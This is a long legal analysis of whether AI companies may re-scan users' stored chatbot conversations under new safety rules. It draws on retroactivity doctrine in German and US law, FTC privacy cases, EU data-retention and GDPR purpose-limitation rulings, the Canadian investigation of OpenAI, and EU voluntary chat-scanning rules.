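Preventing a killing is a much better reason for a retroactive rule than protecting the wine market. The part of the test about expectations is harder for a re-review to meet. Solomon's look-back window was a year, and OpenAI had not warned users that it might judge their old messages by new criteria. But someone who tells a chatbot about plans to shoot people can hardly complain that they expected the company to keep quiet. Users who wrote something alarming but harmless, and relied on the company's description of when it would call the police,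 have a better complaint.

### Closed events and continuing ones

German constitutional law distinguishes between true and apparent retroactivity. A law is truly retroactive if it places a new burden on events that were already over when it was published, such as a new tax on rent that a landlord received last year. The constitution generally forbids this. With apparent retroactivity, the burden begins only after publication but depends on something already under way, such as a tax on next year's rent under an existing lease. Parliament may usually do this, but it must weigh the public interest against people's expectation that the law would stay the same.

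The Federal Constitutional Court's *Corporation tax provision with retroactive effect on surplus profit transfers* (2023) explains how judges do this weighing. A change in German tax law could raise taxes for companies that had signed long agreements to transfer their profits to a parent company. The judges strongly protected companies that signed between March 2003, when Germany's highest tax court published a ruling in such companies' favour, and August 2004, when the government introduced a bill to reverse that ruling. Companies that signed later had less reason to rely on the old law because they had notice of the bill. The judges added that a general hope that the law will not change deserves no special protection.

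This suggests that a company should announce a new rule before applying it to stored chats, so users can delete any they no longer want it to keep. But anyone planning an attack would get the same warning and could delete the evidence.

Lawmakers can't avoid these limits by calling a change a clarification. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislature's clarification of applicable law may be unconstitutional* (2014), the same limits apply when a parliament retroactively clarifies unclear law. OpenAI's looser criteria raise a similar question because they are a new rule for a user whose messages meet them but did not meet the old ones, even though the company still describes its threshold in the same words.

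The German judgment most useful to opponents of re-reviews is about an acquittal. In 1983 a court cleared a man of raping and killing a 17-year-old girl. A law of December 2021 allowed prosecutors to reopen murder cases after an acquittal on strong new evidence, and they reopened this one two months later. In *Provision under § 362 no. 5 of the Code of Criminal Procedure* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down because it broke the constitution's ban on trying someone twice for the same act. The court also found the law truly retroactive for people whose acquittals were already final.

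The judges rejected the argument that better investigative methods justify reopening cases. Progress in forensic science does not show that an earlier trial was unfair, and the rule of law means accepting some wrong verdicts so that cases can end. They also thought that proceedings that could always be reopened would be a heavy burden on victims' families.

The case for re-reviewing old conversations rests on a similar argument about better methods, so a user whom a reviewer decided not to report after reading their messages might ask for the same finality. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the acquitted man knew the result of his trial and could rely on it, while a chatbot user usually doesn't learn that anyone considered calling the police. The judges also limited their absolute rule to final criminal judgments and said that other areas of law can balance finality against other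 interests.

### Landgraf v. USI Film Products

Barbara Landgraf resigned from her job at a Texas factory in 1986 after a co-worker repeatedly harassed her. A trial court found that the harassment had created a hostile workplace but was not severe enough to force her to resign, so under the law at that time she could receive no money. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, Congress gave victims of such harassment a right to damages.

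In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the justices held that she could not use the new law. Courts first ask whether Congress has said which events a law covers. If it hasn't, they presume that the law does not apply to earlier events where it would do any of the following:

- take away rights that someone had when they acted
- increase someone's liability for past conduct
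- impose new duties in connection with transactions already completed

An older case, which the justices cited, shows why the presumption seems fair. In 1882 Congress required Chinese labourers to show a certificate, issued when they left the United States, before they could return. In 1884 the Supreme Court refused to apply this to a man who had left before the requirement existed and so could not have obtained the certificate.

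*Landgraf* also answers a common defence of re-reviews, that the users had already broken the company's rules. The harassment in the factory was already illegal, but the justices still treated the new law as retroactive because it attached a new financial liability to old conduct. Similarly, a user who wrote threats in June knew at most that they could lose their account, and a report to the police is a further consequence.

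The justices also worried that legislatures, which respond to public pressure, may use retroactive laws "as a means of retribution against unpopular groups or individuals". Solomon made the request about three weeks after a mass shooting, and people banned from ChatGPT for writing about violence have little public sympathy. Nothing suggests that this request was meant as retribution, but a later one might be.

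Supporters of the new law argued that it would achieve more if it covered past cases. The justices replied that this is often true of new laws but isn't enough reason to apply them to past cases, because lawmakers have other aims and make compromises to get a law passed. An earlier version of the bill expressly covered old cases, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it in 1990, partly because of what he called its "unfair retroactivity rules". The version that passed left those rules out.

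But *Landgraf* also offers some support for re-reviews. The justices accepted that new laws can govern court procedure and orders about future conduct, even in old disputes. They also recognised good reasons for making a law retroactive, such as responding to emergencies and correcting mistakes, but wanted Congress to make that choice openly, after considering whether it was unfair. An AI company could do the same by stating in each new safety rule whether it covers stored conversations, and why.

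### Privacy policies and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has applied a version of the principle to companies in cases about customer data they already held when they changed their rules.

Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, promised in its privacy policy not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting marketers its customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and the age ranges and gender of their children. In June it rewrote the policy to allow this, but did not contact existing customers and kept renting out the information they had given under the old policy.

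The FTC charged Gateway in 2004 with breaking its promises and failing to announce the change. It separately charged that applying the new policy to old data was itself unfair. Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Under the settlement, Gateway could share the old data only if customers actively agreed, and it could not apply later material changes retroactively without consent. It also gave up the $4,608 it had earned.

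The second case involved more sensitive data. Vitagene, later renamed 1Health.io, sold DNA tests and reports on customers' health. It had promised to share their information only in limited circumstances, for example with a customer's doctor. In 2020 it changed its policy to allow sharing with businesses such as supermarket chains and makers of food supplements, without notifying earlier customers or asking for their consent. In September 2023 the FTC finalised an order that required the company to pay $75,000 and forbade it to share health data with third parties without express consent, whether customers had provided the data before or after the change.

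The following February, the FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to start sharing users' data, or training AI on it, and to announce this only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms. The warning remained in place after the agency's leadership changed. *The FTC's Privacy Program* (Freeman and Bowling, 2025) still listed it as "in", but listed earlier guidance about biased products as "out".

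These cases do not forbid every new use of old data. Both companies broke promises for commercial reasons, and both settled, so no judge ruled on the agency's reasoning. American law also treats a practice as unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A report that prevents a shooting has a benefit that renting out phone numbers lacks. European data protection law has its own test for new uses of old data.

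The FTC's approach therefore protects users best when a company has made a clear promise. If a company told users that it would scan their chats only for child sexual abuse material, later searching them for drug offences would look much like Gateway's conduct. OpenAI had told users that its staff might read their chats to investigate abuse, so a re-review of flagged threats is harder to call a broken promise. Anthropic was more cautious with its 2025 training policy, which did not cover old chats unless the user resumed them.

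### Are a company's rules like laws?

Opponents of the principle point out that most of these rules bind lawmakers and courts. A state can imprison people and take their money, and few people can easily leave it, whereas a company can close an account and the user can open another elsewhere. Even when a company reports a user to the police, it only passes on information, and the police decide what to do under ordinary law.

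Many of the rules are also about punishment. Article 7 would be relevant if a company fined users under a rule it had just invented, but a referral is meant to protect someone. Fuller's argument is weaker here too. Users need to know what they may write, but they can avoid threatening to kill people without knowing the exact threshold for a referral.

Another objection is that when a court interprets an old law in a new way, it normally applies the new interpretation to the case in front of it, even though the events happened years before. *Ex post facto law*, a scholarly article, observes that people complain about this less often than about retroactive statutes. Beswick defends the practice in the *Yale Law Journal*, arguing that courts can only settle disputes over rights with hindsight. A reviewer who rereads an old threat with better knowledge of how attackers behave is arguably closer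 to a judge than to a legislature. The analogy is reasonable when the reviewer applies the same standard more accurately, but not when the company has lowered the standard.

The weakest objection is that users accept terms that usually reserve the company's right to change them. Gotshall (2004), in *Website Privacy Policies*, concluded from the Gateway case that such a clause does not let a company apply changes to data it has already collected. The consent is also weak because few users read terms before agreeing, as VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* notes. VentureBeat adds that many updates only spell out what the old terms already allowed. Users lose less from such a change, but the company should be able to point to the old wording.

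The main reply to all these objections is that an AI company's power over its users can be comparable to a government's. A ban can cut someone off from years of saved work, and a company's decision to refer a user to the police can bring armed officers to their home. The user gets no hearing first, and usually no notice. The FTC has noted that switching between digital services can be difficult, so users may have no remedy when a company goes back on its commitments. Moving to a rival also doesn't help with old conversations if the first company still has them.

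Fuller would probably have accepted part of this reply. He counted the internal rules of churches, universities and trade unions as systems of law, and thought the United States alone had hundreds of thousands of such systems. On that view, a usage policy that governs hundreds of millions of people should meet the same basic standards as a statute, including a ban on punishing people under rules that did not exist when they acted.

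The reply works better for bans than for referrals. A ban under a new content rule punishes a user for something the company used to allow, and the company can avoid that unfairness by applying the rule only to conversations after its start date. A referral may also harm the user, but someone else could die if the company delays it. A company that finds an old threat that still seems dangerous could report it without banning the user for messages its rules allowed at the time.

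## Whether rulings against governments apply to AI companies

The judgments from *Digital Rights Ireland* onwards mostly concern metadata that states forced phone companies to keep. AI companies keep conversations by choice, which suggests that the judgments don't cover them. But conversations are content, so AI companies may need even better reasons for keeping them than the phone companies did.

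### Differences between a state and a company

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Court of Justice applied in those cases, binds EU institutions and the member states when they carry out EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights binds only states, so nobody can sue OpenAI at the European Court of Human Rights.

The two situations also differ in practice. A Swede who wanted a phone in 2013 couldn't stop the operator from storing the call records, but a ChatGPT user can delete a chat or move to another service. Phone companies had little use for old records once customers had paid their bills, whereas many people want to reread their old chats.

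A comparison with the post supports the same conclusion. A postal worker may not copy a letter, but its recipient may keep it for life. An AI company is more like the recipient, because its computers have to process a message to answer it. Banks keep customers' letters for years, and nobody thinks the retention rulings forbid this.

The user's choice is less free than this argument implies. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and settings of five chatbots. On at least two of them, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows that conversation to be used for training even if the user has opted out. People also tell chatbots about private matters, such as their marriages, that few would write to their bank about.

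### Why content may need more protection

A woman's chat log might contain her symptoms, what she fears they mean and what she hasn't told her husband, while her phone record might show only that she called a clinic for nine minutes. EFF compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and argues that American police should need a warrant to read someone's chats. Legal experts interviewed for *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck) think chat logs can be richer evidence than search histories, because they include the background the user supplied and the exchange that followed.

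The police can also obtain what a company stores for itself. The second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes a new kind of demand, the reverse-prompt warrant, which police use to ask a company for everyone who typed certain words, without naming a suspect. This works only for prompts that the company still has.

In 2015 the Court of Justice held that generalised access to content by public authorities violates the essence of privacy. The ruling shows how seriously judges take content, but it doesn't make an AI company's own storage unlawful, because keeping everyone's chats doesn't in itself give the police general access to them.

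The Strasbourg court has, however, ruled on a case in which a private company read an employee's messages, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A Romanian employer monitored the messaging account of an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, including messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for using it privately at work. The judges found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy because its courts hadn't properly checked whether the employer had warned him, how much it had read or whether it could have used less intrusive methods. So national courts may have to ask a company much the same questions that the Strasbourg judges ask a government.

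### Which European law covers a chatbot

If the e-Privacy Directive's confidentiality rule covered chatbots, AI companies would need users' consent or a special law for much of the storing and scanning they now do.

The directive probably doesn't cover an ordinary chat with a chatbot. It applies to services that let a limited number of people exchange information directly and choose who receives it. Email and messaging apps fit this definition, but a conversation with a chatbot has only one person in it. Someone could object that the EU also counts messages between a person and a company, but that description fits a customer writing to a shop's staff better than a user whose messages no employee normally reads. No EU court appears to have decided the question.

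Group chats, in which several people talk to each other and to the chatbot, are harder to classify. The definition excludes services where messaging between people is only a minor extra, and an AI company could argue that its group chats fit this exception. If that argument failed, the directive would protect what a user writes to friends in a group chat but not what the same user writes to the chatbot alone.

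The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. This designation doesn't settle whether rulings against governments apply to AI companies. The act addresses the risks that large online services create for society. It forbids states to impose a general duty on such services to monitor what they store, but it doesn't stop a company from monitoring by choice.

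The privacy rules that apply to a service depend on how the law classifies it. Until 20 December 2020, only the GDPR governed messaging apps' scanning of private messages for images of child sexual abuse, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). The next day, a wider definition brought messaging apps under the e-Privacy Directive, and the same scanning needed a special exemption. Chatbots are probably outside that directive now, as messaging apps were before the change.

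| | If the e-Privacy Directive applies | If only the GDPR applies |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chats | Needs the users' consent or a law for a listed purpose | Needs a lawful basis; allowed only as long as the purpose requires |
| Scanning chats for threats | The same | Possible without consent if the company's legitimate interests outweigh the users' |
| A law that makes companies keep everyone's data to fight crime | Generally forbidden | Very likely forbidden too |

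The last row rests on a less famous part of *La Quadrature du Net*. French law also required hosting companies, which store material users put online, to keep data about those users. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR, read together with the Charter, ruled out a general duty of this kind even for companies the e-Privacy Directive did not cover. The retention rulings would therefore apply to a government order that AI companies keep every chat, however the law classifies chatbots. That classification matters mainly for what companies do voluntarily.

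### Schrems v. Meta and the SCHUFA cases

The GDPR binds companies directly, and the Court of Justice has used it to limit how long they may keep data.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, received Facebook ads aimed at gay people although he hadn't put his sexual orientation on his profile. Facebook's owner, Meta, combined what users did on Facebook with data about their activity on other websites and apps. Austria's Supreme Court asked whether Meta could use all this data for advertising without any limit on time or the type of data.

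On 4 October 2024, in case C-446/21, the Court held that a company could not keep users' data indefinitely to target ads, or use every type of data without distinction for that purpose. It found both practices disproportionate under the GDPR's data minimisation rule, which allows a company to use only the data its purpose requires. The Court was also concerned that such extensive tracking could make people feel under constant surveillance, a concern it had raised about phone records in *Digital Rights Ireland*. But it did not set a maximum period and left the details to the Austrian courts.

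The ruling is clearly relevant to advertising in chatbots. According to Christakis, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and the choice of ads can depend on past chats if the user has turned on memory. Choosing ads for users in Europe based on everything they had ever typed would come close to what the Court forbade.

Safety is a more important purpose than advertising and could justify keeping some chats longer. Keeping them indefinitely would be harder to justify, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI set no end date for flagged chats.

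The SCHUFA cases concerned a private company that kept public information for too long. SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency, and banks and landlords use its records to judge whether people will pay. Courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. Germany publishes such decisions in an official online register for six months. SCHUFA copied them and kept its copies for three years, the period set by an industry code of conduct.

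On 7 December 2023, in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22, the Court held that SCHUFA could not keep the information longer than the public register did. The release from debt is meant to let people take part in economic life again, and a credit agency that keeps a record of the insolvency for years makes that harder. German lawmakers had decided that six months was long enough, and an industry code could not override their decision. People could also require SCHUFA to erase data it had kept unlawfully.

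No public register of chatbot conversations exists, so the SCHUFA rule can't be applied directly. But its reasoning could apply after an AI company refers a user to the police. If the police investigate, find no danger and later delete their file because the law requires it, the company would need a good reason of its own to keep a record of the user as potentially violent for several more years.

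Under these two rulings, only some of the tests that judges have used against governments apply to companies. Companies must set an end date for storing data and distinguish between types of data. But neither ruling required the company to suspect a customer before storing that customer's data, so the central objection to the phone records laws, that they covered people with no link to any crime, has no clear equivalent for a company that needs the data to run its service. The objection is stronger when the company keeps an unflagged chat only in case it later proves dangerous, because a government would store the chat for the same reason.

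### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have investigated OpenAI's retention practices in more detail. Their investigation began in 2023 and covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They published their findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). All four found that OpenAI had released these models without a finished policy on keeping and deleting personal information.

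OpenAI limited how long it kept some data. It told the regulators that it deleted conversations within 30 days if users closed their accounts or switched off their chat history, with exceptions for fraud and legal matters. It filtered chats chosen for training to remove identifying details, separated them from users' accounts and kept them for up to three years. It set no time limit for the raw text it had collected from the internet, which it kept "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models.

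OpenAI argued that it needed the raw text to repeat earlier training runs, check how the data affected the results and improve its filters. The regulators replied that old data can be wrong or sensitive, that some of it may have disappeared from the web since OpenAI copied it, and that such a large collection attracts thieves. OpenAI also said that it regularly reviewed whether it still needed its training data, but it gave them no internal policy or other document to prove it.

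OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it had complied with the law in most respects. It had retired both models by then. It told the regulators that it had since adopted a formal retention policy and a schedule for how long it keeps customers' data. Raw datasets that it no longer needs for training would go into a locked archive open to only a few employees. OpenAI also promised to confirm within six months that it had strong controls on this archive, and to send the regulators quarterly reports.

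The federal commissioner accepted these promises and declared the retention complaint "conditionally resolved". Quebec's regulator did not, and it lists retention as unresolved in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Quebec's law requires a company to destroy or anonymise personal information once it has served its purpose, and the regulator wanted OpenAI to tell users specifically, when it collects their data, that it plans to keep some of it for further model development and as a historical record.

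The finding is good evidence that a major AI company launched a product used by millions before it had decided how long to keep their data. It is weaker evidence about how long the company should keep that data, because the regulators did not rule that 30 days or three years was too long, and their retention chapter is mostly about training data rather than chats that OpenAI keeps for safety.

Canadian law sometimes requires companies to keep data for longer. In British Columbia and Quebec, a company that uses personal information to make a decision about someone has to keep it for at least a year, so that the person can see it. If OpenAI bans a user because of a chat, this rule arguably requires it to keep the chat for at least a year. Deleting everything after 30 days could leave the user unable to challenge the ban.

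No European regulator appears to have decided yet how long a chatbot company may keep its users' conversations. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, but mainly over the legal basis for using people's data, the privacy notice and the lack of effective age checks.

### When a government asks a company to search

The distinction between states and companies becomes less clear when a government asks a company to search its records, as when Evan Solomon asked OpenAI in March 2026 to re-review a year of flagged conversations. Constitutional limits apply to such a search only if it counts as the state's rather than the company's own. In that case, the police may need a warrant, and a court may throw out the results.

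In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict private people unless they act as the government's agents. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents didn't need a warrant to look at what the employees had already found.

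A company can become an agent of the government without receiving an order. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that allowed railways to test staff for drugs and alcohol after certain incidents but did not require them to. The government had removed legal obstacles to the tests, made clear that it wanted them and given itself access to the results. The Supreme Court held that this was enough encouragement for the Fourth Amendment to apply, although it found the tests reasonable.

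American judges have mostly treated technology companies' scans for child abuse images as private searches. Federal law requires the companies to report such images when they find them but not to look for them, and the companies have their own reasons to keep the images off their services. But in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator still needed a warrant to open four email attachments that Google's software had matched to known images but no Google employee had opened. Some other courts have disagreed. Under *Wilson*, police could be more likely to need a warrant to read a chat that only a classifier had flagged than one that OpenAI's reviewers had already read.

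Canadian judges ask whether a private search would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards at a bus station smelled cannabis, had a locker opened and found the drug inside. They put it back and called the police, who took it without a warrant. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the guards had acted on their own. General encouragement to help fight crime doesn't usually make someone an agent of the state, and the police normally have to intervene in the particular case. The Court still excluded the cannabis from the trial, because the guards' search had not ended the locker user's right to privacy against the police.

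Solomon's request falls between these examples. It was more specific than a general appeal, since the minister asked one company to re-examine a defined set of files and consider sending some to the police. The government was also considering new laws for the industry, which gave OpenAI a reason to cooperate. An American judge might see a resemblance to the railway rules. But Solomon cited no power to compel a search and named no suspect, and OpenAI would decide which users to report. The company also had its own reasons to look for other dangerous users after Tumbler Ridge.

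Under the Canadian test, much would depend on when and why OpenAI started its re-review. By Solomon's account, Altman confirmed during their call that it was under way. If OpenAI began before anyone in government asked, a court could more easily treat the search as private. If OpenAI began because of the request, or chose the one-year window to satisfy the minister, a defendant could argue that the government caused the search. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published enough to show which happened.

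An informal request may therefore be bad for both users and prosecutors, because no judge reviews it and prosecutors can't be sure that a court will admit the evidence. A formal order with a defined scope would at least make clear who was responsible for the search, and users could challenge it.

The company also needs legal authority to make a referral. Christakis points out that such referrals rely on emergency-disclosure rules written decades ago for email and messaging. The American rule lets a provider voluntarily disclose the content of messages if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires it to act without delay, a test that an old threat would often fail.

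### Voluntary scanning in the EU

The EU has spent years on a related problem. It wants messaging companies to search for child sexual abuse material but doesn't want to force them all to. In 2021 it gave them a temporary exemption from the e-Privacy Directive, and it later extended the exemption once, to April 2026. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected a further extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. Parliament had wanted a shorter and narrower extension.

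The exemption lapsed on 3 April. The day before, Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026) warned that providers would have no legal cover for scanning private messages. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on 4 April that they would continue scanning anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*. For more than three months, some of the world's largest companies scanned messages without the exemption that EU lawmakers considered necessary.

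In July the EU adopted a new exemption, which lasts until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that it leaves out end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. The European Parliament and Council attached detailed conditions:

- The company may scan only for child sexual abuse material and for adults who approach children for sex.
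- Software that scans text may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what a message means.
- A person has to confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown material before the company reports it.
- The company has to publish its error rates and give users a way to complain.
- It has to delete data about a suspected case when it no longer needs it, and after 12 months at the latest. If it finds nothing suspicious, it has to delete the data at once.

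The law's preamble supports applying the reasoning in the retention rulings to companies. Even when companies scan messages voluntarily, it treats the scanning as an interference with users' fundamental rights that has to be necessary and proportionate. It also warns against permanent "general and indiscriminate monitoring and analysis of the communications of all users", which is almost the phrase the Court of Justice used about phone records.

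The European Parliament, the Commission and the national governments have not agreed on permanent rules. Parliament wants searches to target particular users with a judge's approval, but the other two disagree, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports from a leaked German diplomatic cable that at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December 2026, but important points were still open six days earlier, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption continues.

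AI companies probably don't need this exemption for ordinary chats, so its conditions don't bind them there. For example, if someone in France describes a plan to attack a school in an unencrypted message to a friend, the exemption doesn't permit the messaging company to scan for it. But if the same person types the same words to a chatbot, the AI company can scan them under the GDPR's looser test. It may also keep them for longer than the 12 months that the EU allows for suspected child abuse. Anthropic's period for flagged chats, for instance, is two years.

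## What makes a re-scan retroactive

Every re-scan covers old conversations, but this alone doesn't make it retroactive in the sense Fuller objected to. When a company re-scans stored chats, up to three things are new: the rule it enforces, the tool it uses to find violations, and the use it makes of the data.

Suppose a user asked a chatbot in October how to burn down a rival's restaurant without getting caught. The usage policy already prohibited this, but nobody at the company noticed. In March, the company runs a better classifier over its stored chats and finds the request. It is using a new tool to enforce an existing rule, much as police do when they run a new DNA test on a sample from an old burglary. The user could have known the rule in October, and the company did not promise privacy by failing to notice the request for five months.

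A lower threshold for referring chats to the police is a new rule. If the company drops a condition that used to prevent such a referral, officers may visit the user over words that would not have led to a visit in October.

A company can also use data in a new way without changing its rules or software. For example, it might have always scanned messages as they arrived and stored them only so that users could reread them. If it then searches the stored messages for threats, it is doing something users had no reason to expect. The FTC's case against Gateway Learning was about a change of this kind.

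Rules and tools are harder to separate with classifiers than with DNA tests. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so if the labellers followed the March policy, the tool will enforce it. A company can also lower the score at which it flags a chat. This only gives reviewers more to read if a person judges each flagged chat under the October rule, but it has the same effect as a stricter rule if the software automatically bans users above the cut-off.

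One way to tell a missed violation from a new rule is to imagine that a careful reviewer had read the whole chat in October, under the rules then in force. If the company would have taken the same action on that reviewer's report, it is only catching a violation it missed. OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge user's messages in June 2025, and the company decided not to call the police. It would have called them under its later criteria, so a re-review of that account applies a new rule. It does not use the data for a new purpose, since staff had originally opened the messages to investigate abuse.

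### The GDPR's test for new uses

Under the GDPR, a company has to state its purposes by the time it collects the data. It may later use the data for a different purpose if the user consents, or if EU or national law authorises this for aims such as preventing crime. Otherwise the company has to work out whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors, though others may count too:

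1. the link between the two purposes
2. the context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the user
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it concerns matters such as health, religion or criminal offences
4. the possible consequences for the people the data is about
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained the test in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a separate database to run tests and correct errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security holes in order to report them, told Digi that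 he had accessed its data on about 322,000 people, and sent one line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the hole, deleted the copy and notified the Hungarian data protection authority, which fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000).

The judges saw little wrong with making the copy. Errors in the customer database could disrupt the service customers had signed up for, so correcting them was closely linked to the original purpose, and customers would expect it. Nothing before the Court suggested that the data was sensitive or that the copying itself had harmed anyone. The judges left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, an article on the follow-up by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the copy was found compatible with the original purpose.

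A company that copies data for a new purpose must meet the storage limitation rule as well as the purpose limitation rule, so it must delete the copy once it has finished with that purpose. The Hungarian authority found that Digi had kept its copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose. Digi called this an oversight, but the Court said the reason was irrelevant.

An AI company could easily repeat Digi's mistake when it runs a new classifier over a year of chats. Engineers may copy the chats into a separate system, and the classifier will score every conversation, including the harmless ones. Under the reasoning in *Digi*, the company has to delete the copy when the re-scan ends, and the scores too unless it can show that it still needs them. The ruling also weakens the argument for keeping every chat in case the company builds a better classifier, because the company would struggle to show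 how long it needs to keep them for that purpose.

### The five factors applied to threats of violence

A company might run a new classifier over everyone's chats from the past year to find people who may be planning to kill someone. It may not need the test if its privacy policy has always said that it searches stored chats for this reason, but it is more likely to need it if it told users only that it stores chats so they can reread them.

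The CJEU requires a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purpose for which data was collected and the purpose of its later use. Digi was repairing the database that its service depended on, whereas an AI company doesn't need to search old chats for users who might commit murder in order to show people their chat history. The link is closer when someone has asked the chatbot for help with an attack than when they have only confided a violent thought, because in the first case the company is preventing misuse of its own product.

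The context depends largely on what the company has told its users. Someone who knows that software checks each message for threats as it arrives has less reason to be surprised by a later check for threats than someone who chose a service because it advertised private conversations.

The nature of the data weighs most heavily against a re-scan. A year of chats will include discussion of illnesses, affairs, religious doubts and political opinions, and the classifier has to process all of it to find a handful of threats. The GDPR gives several of these subjects extra protection, and the company would need a specific exception to process data about them.

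Most users would face no consequences, but a few could lose their accounts or be visited by police, some of them by mistake. Under the law, consequences for other people mentioned in the data also count. If a user names someone they want to kill, the chat is partly about that person, and a re-scan might save their life. A re-scan for newly forbidden fiction would have no such benefit to weigh against the harm.

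The company has the most control over safeguards. It can remove names before the scan, have a person check every hit before anything happens to the user, and immediately delete the results for everyone else.

Bird & Bird suggests that satisfying even one factor may be enough, but that is optimistic. The CJEU told judges to take all five into account, and good safeguards don't make a year of intimate conversations less sensitive. A general re-scan would probably fail if the company had never told users it might do one. A re-review of threats that staff already read has a much better chance, even if the result may be harsher, because it covers few people and continues an investigation of abuse. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of review.

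### Searching chats in order to tell the police

Passing the compatibility test may not be enough. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, stresses that Article 6(4) is not by itself a legal ground for using data. Under the GDPR's preamble, a compatible use needs no ground beyond the one that allowed the collection, but a company that stored chats to provide a service would still have to explain how that ground covers a search for threats.

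The most likely legal ground is the company's own "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against those of its users. In 2023 the CJEU examined this ground in C-252/21, a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority about combining Facebook users' data with data from other websites and apps. The court accepted that keeping a network secure is a legitimate interest, but held that a commercial company cannot in principle claim such an interest in sharing information with the police to prevent or detect crime, because this is unrelated to its business. It also held that Meta could not justify its processing by the need to protect people's lives "in a purely abstract and preventive manner".

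On a strict reading of the ruling, a company could not re-scan chats to find people to report. But under the GDPR's preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, a company has a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security in individual cases. The best way to reconcile the two is by scale, since the ruling concerned processing everybody's data and the preamble concerns particular incidents. A company that finds a threat while keeping its own service safe can report it, but it has a much weaker case for searching everyone's chats to produce reports.

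A company may have another route when the user has named a target. According to Matheson's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interests*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) thinks a company can sometimes rely on the interests of a specific third party instead of its own. A plausible example is a former partner whom the user has threatened. This helps with a referral more than with a general re-scan, because the company doesn't know who the targets are until it has searched. Digital Policy Alert reports that the board has since adopted a final version of the guidelines.

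British law is more permissive. It now lists tackling crime as a "recognised" legitimate interest, which a company doesn't have to weigh against its users' interests. *Crime condition*, guidance from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), adds that companies must still meet their other data protection obligations.

### Notice and the right to object

Article 13(3) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) also requires a company to tell users about a new purpose before using their data for it. The article makes an exception only for people who already have the information, not for cases where the warning might lead someone planning an attack to delete their chats.

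The company can reduce this problem by saying in its terms from the start that it may search stored chats for threats to life whenever its tools improve. New users then already have notice, and the company need not announce each re-scan. For chats written before the clause existed, the company would still have to announce the change, wait, and accept that it will lose some evidence. It might lose less than one would expect. The Tumbler Ridge attacker kept using ChatGPT until the day of the killings, months after OpenAI had banned the first account, though one case is weak evidence of how other attackers behave.

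The EDPB's *OSS case digest legitimate interest* (2026), which reviews regulators' decisions in cross-border cases, has a section on companies that try to claim a legitimate interest retroactively. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that a company relying on legitimate interest must tell users what that interest is when it collects their data.

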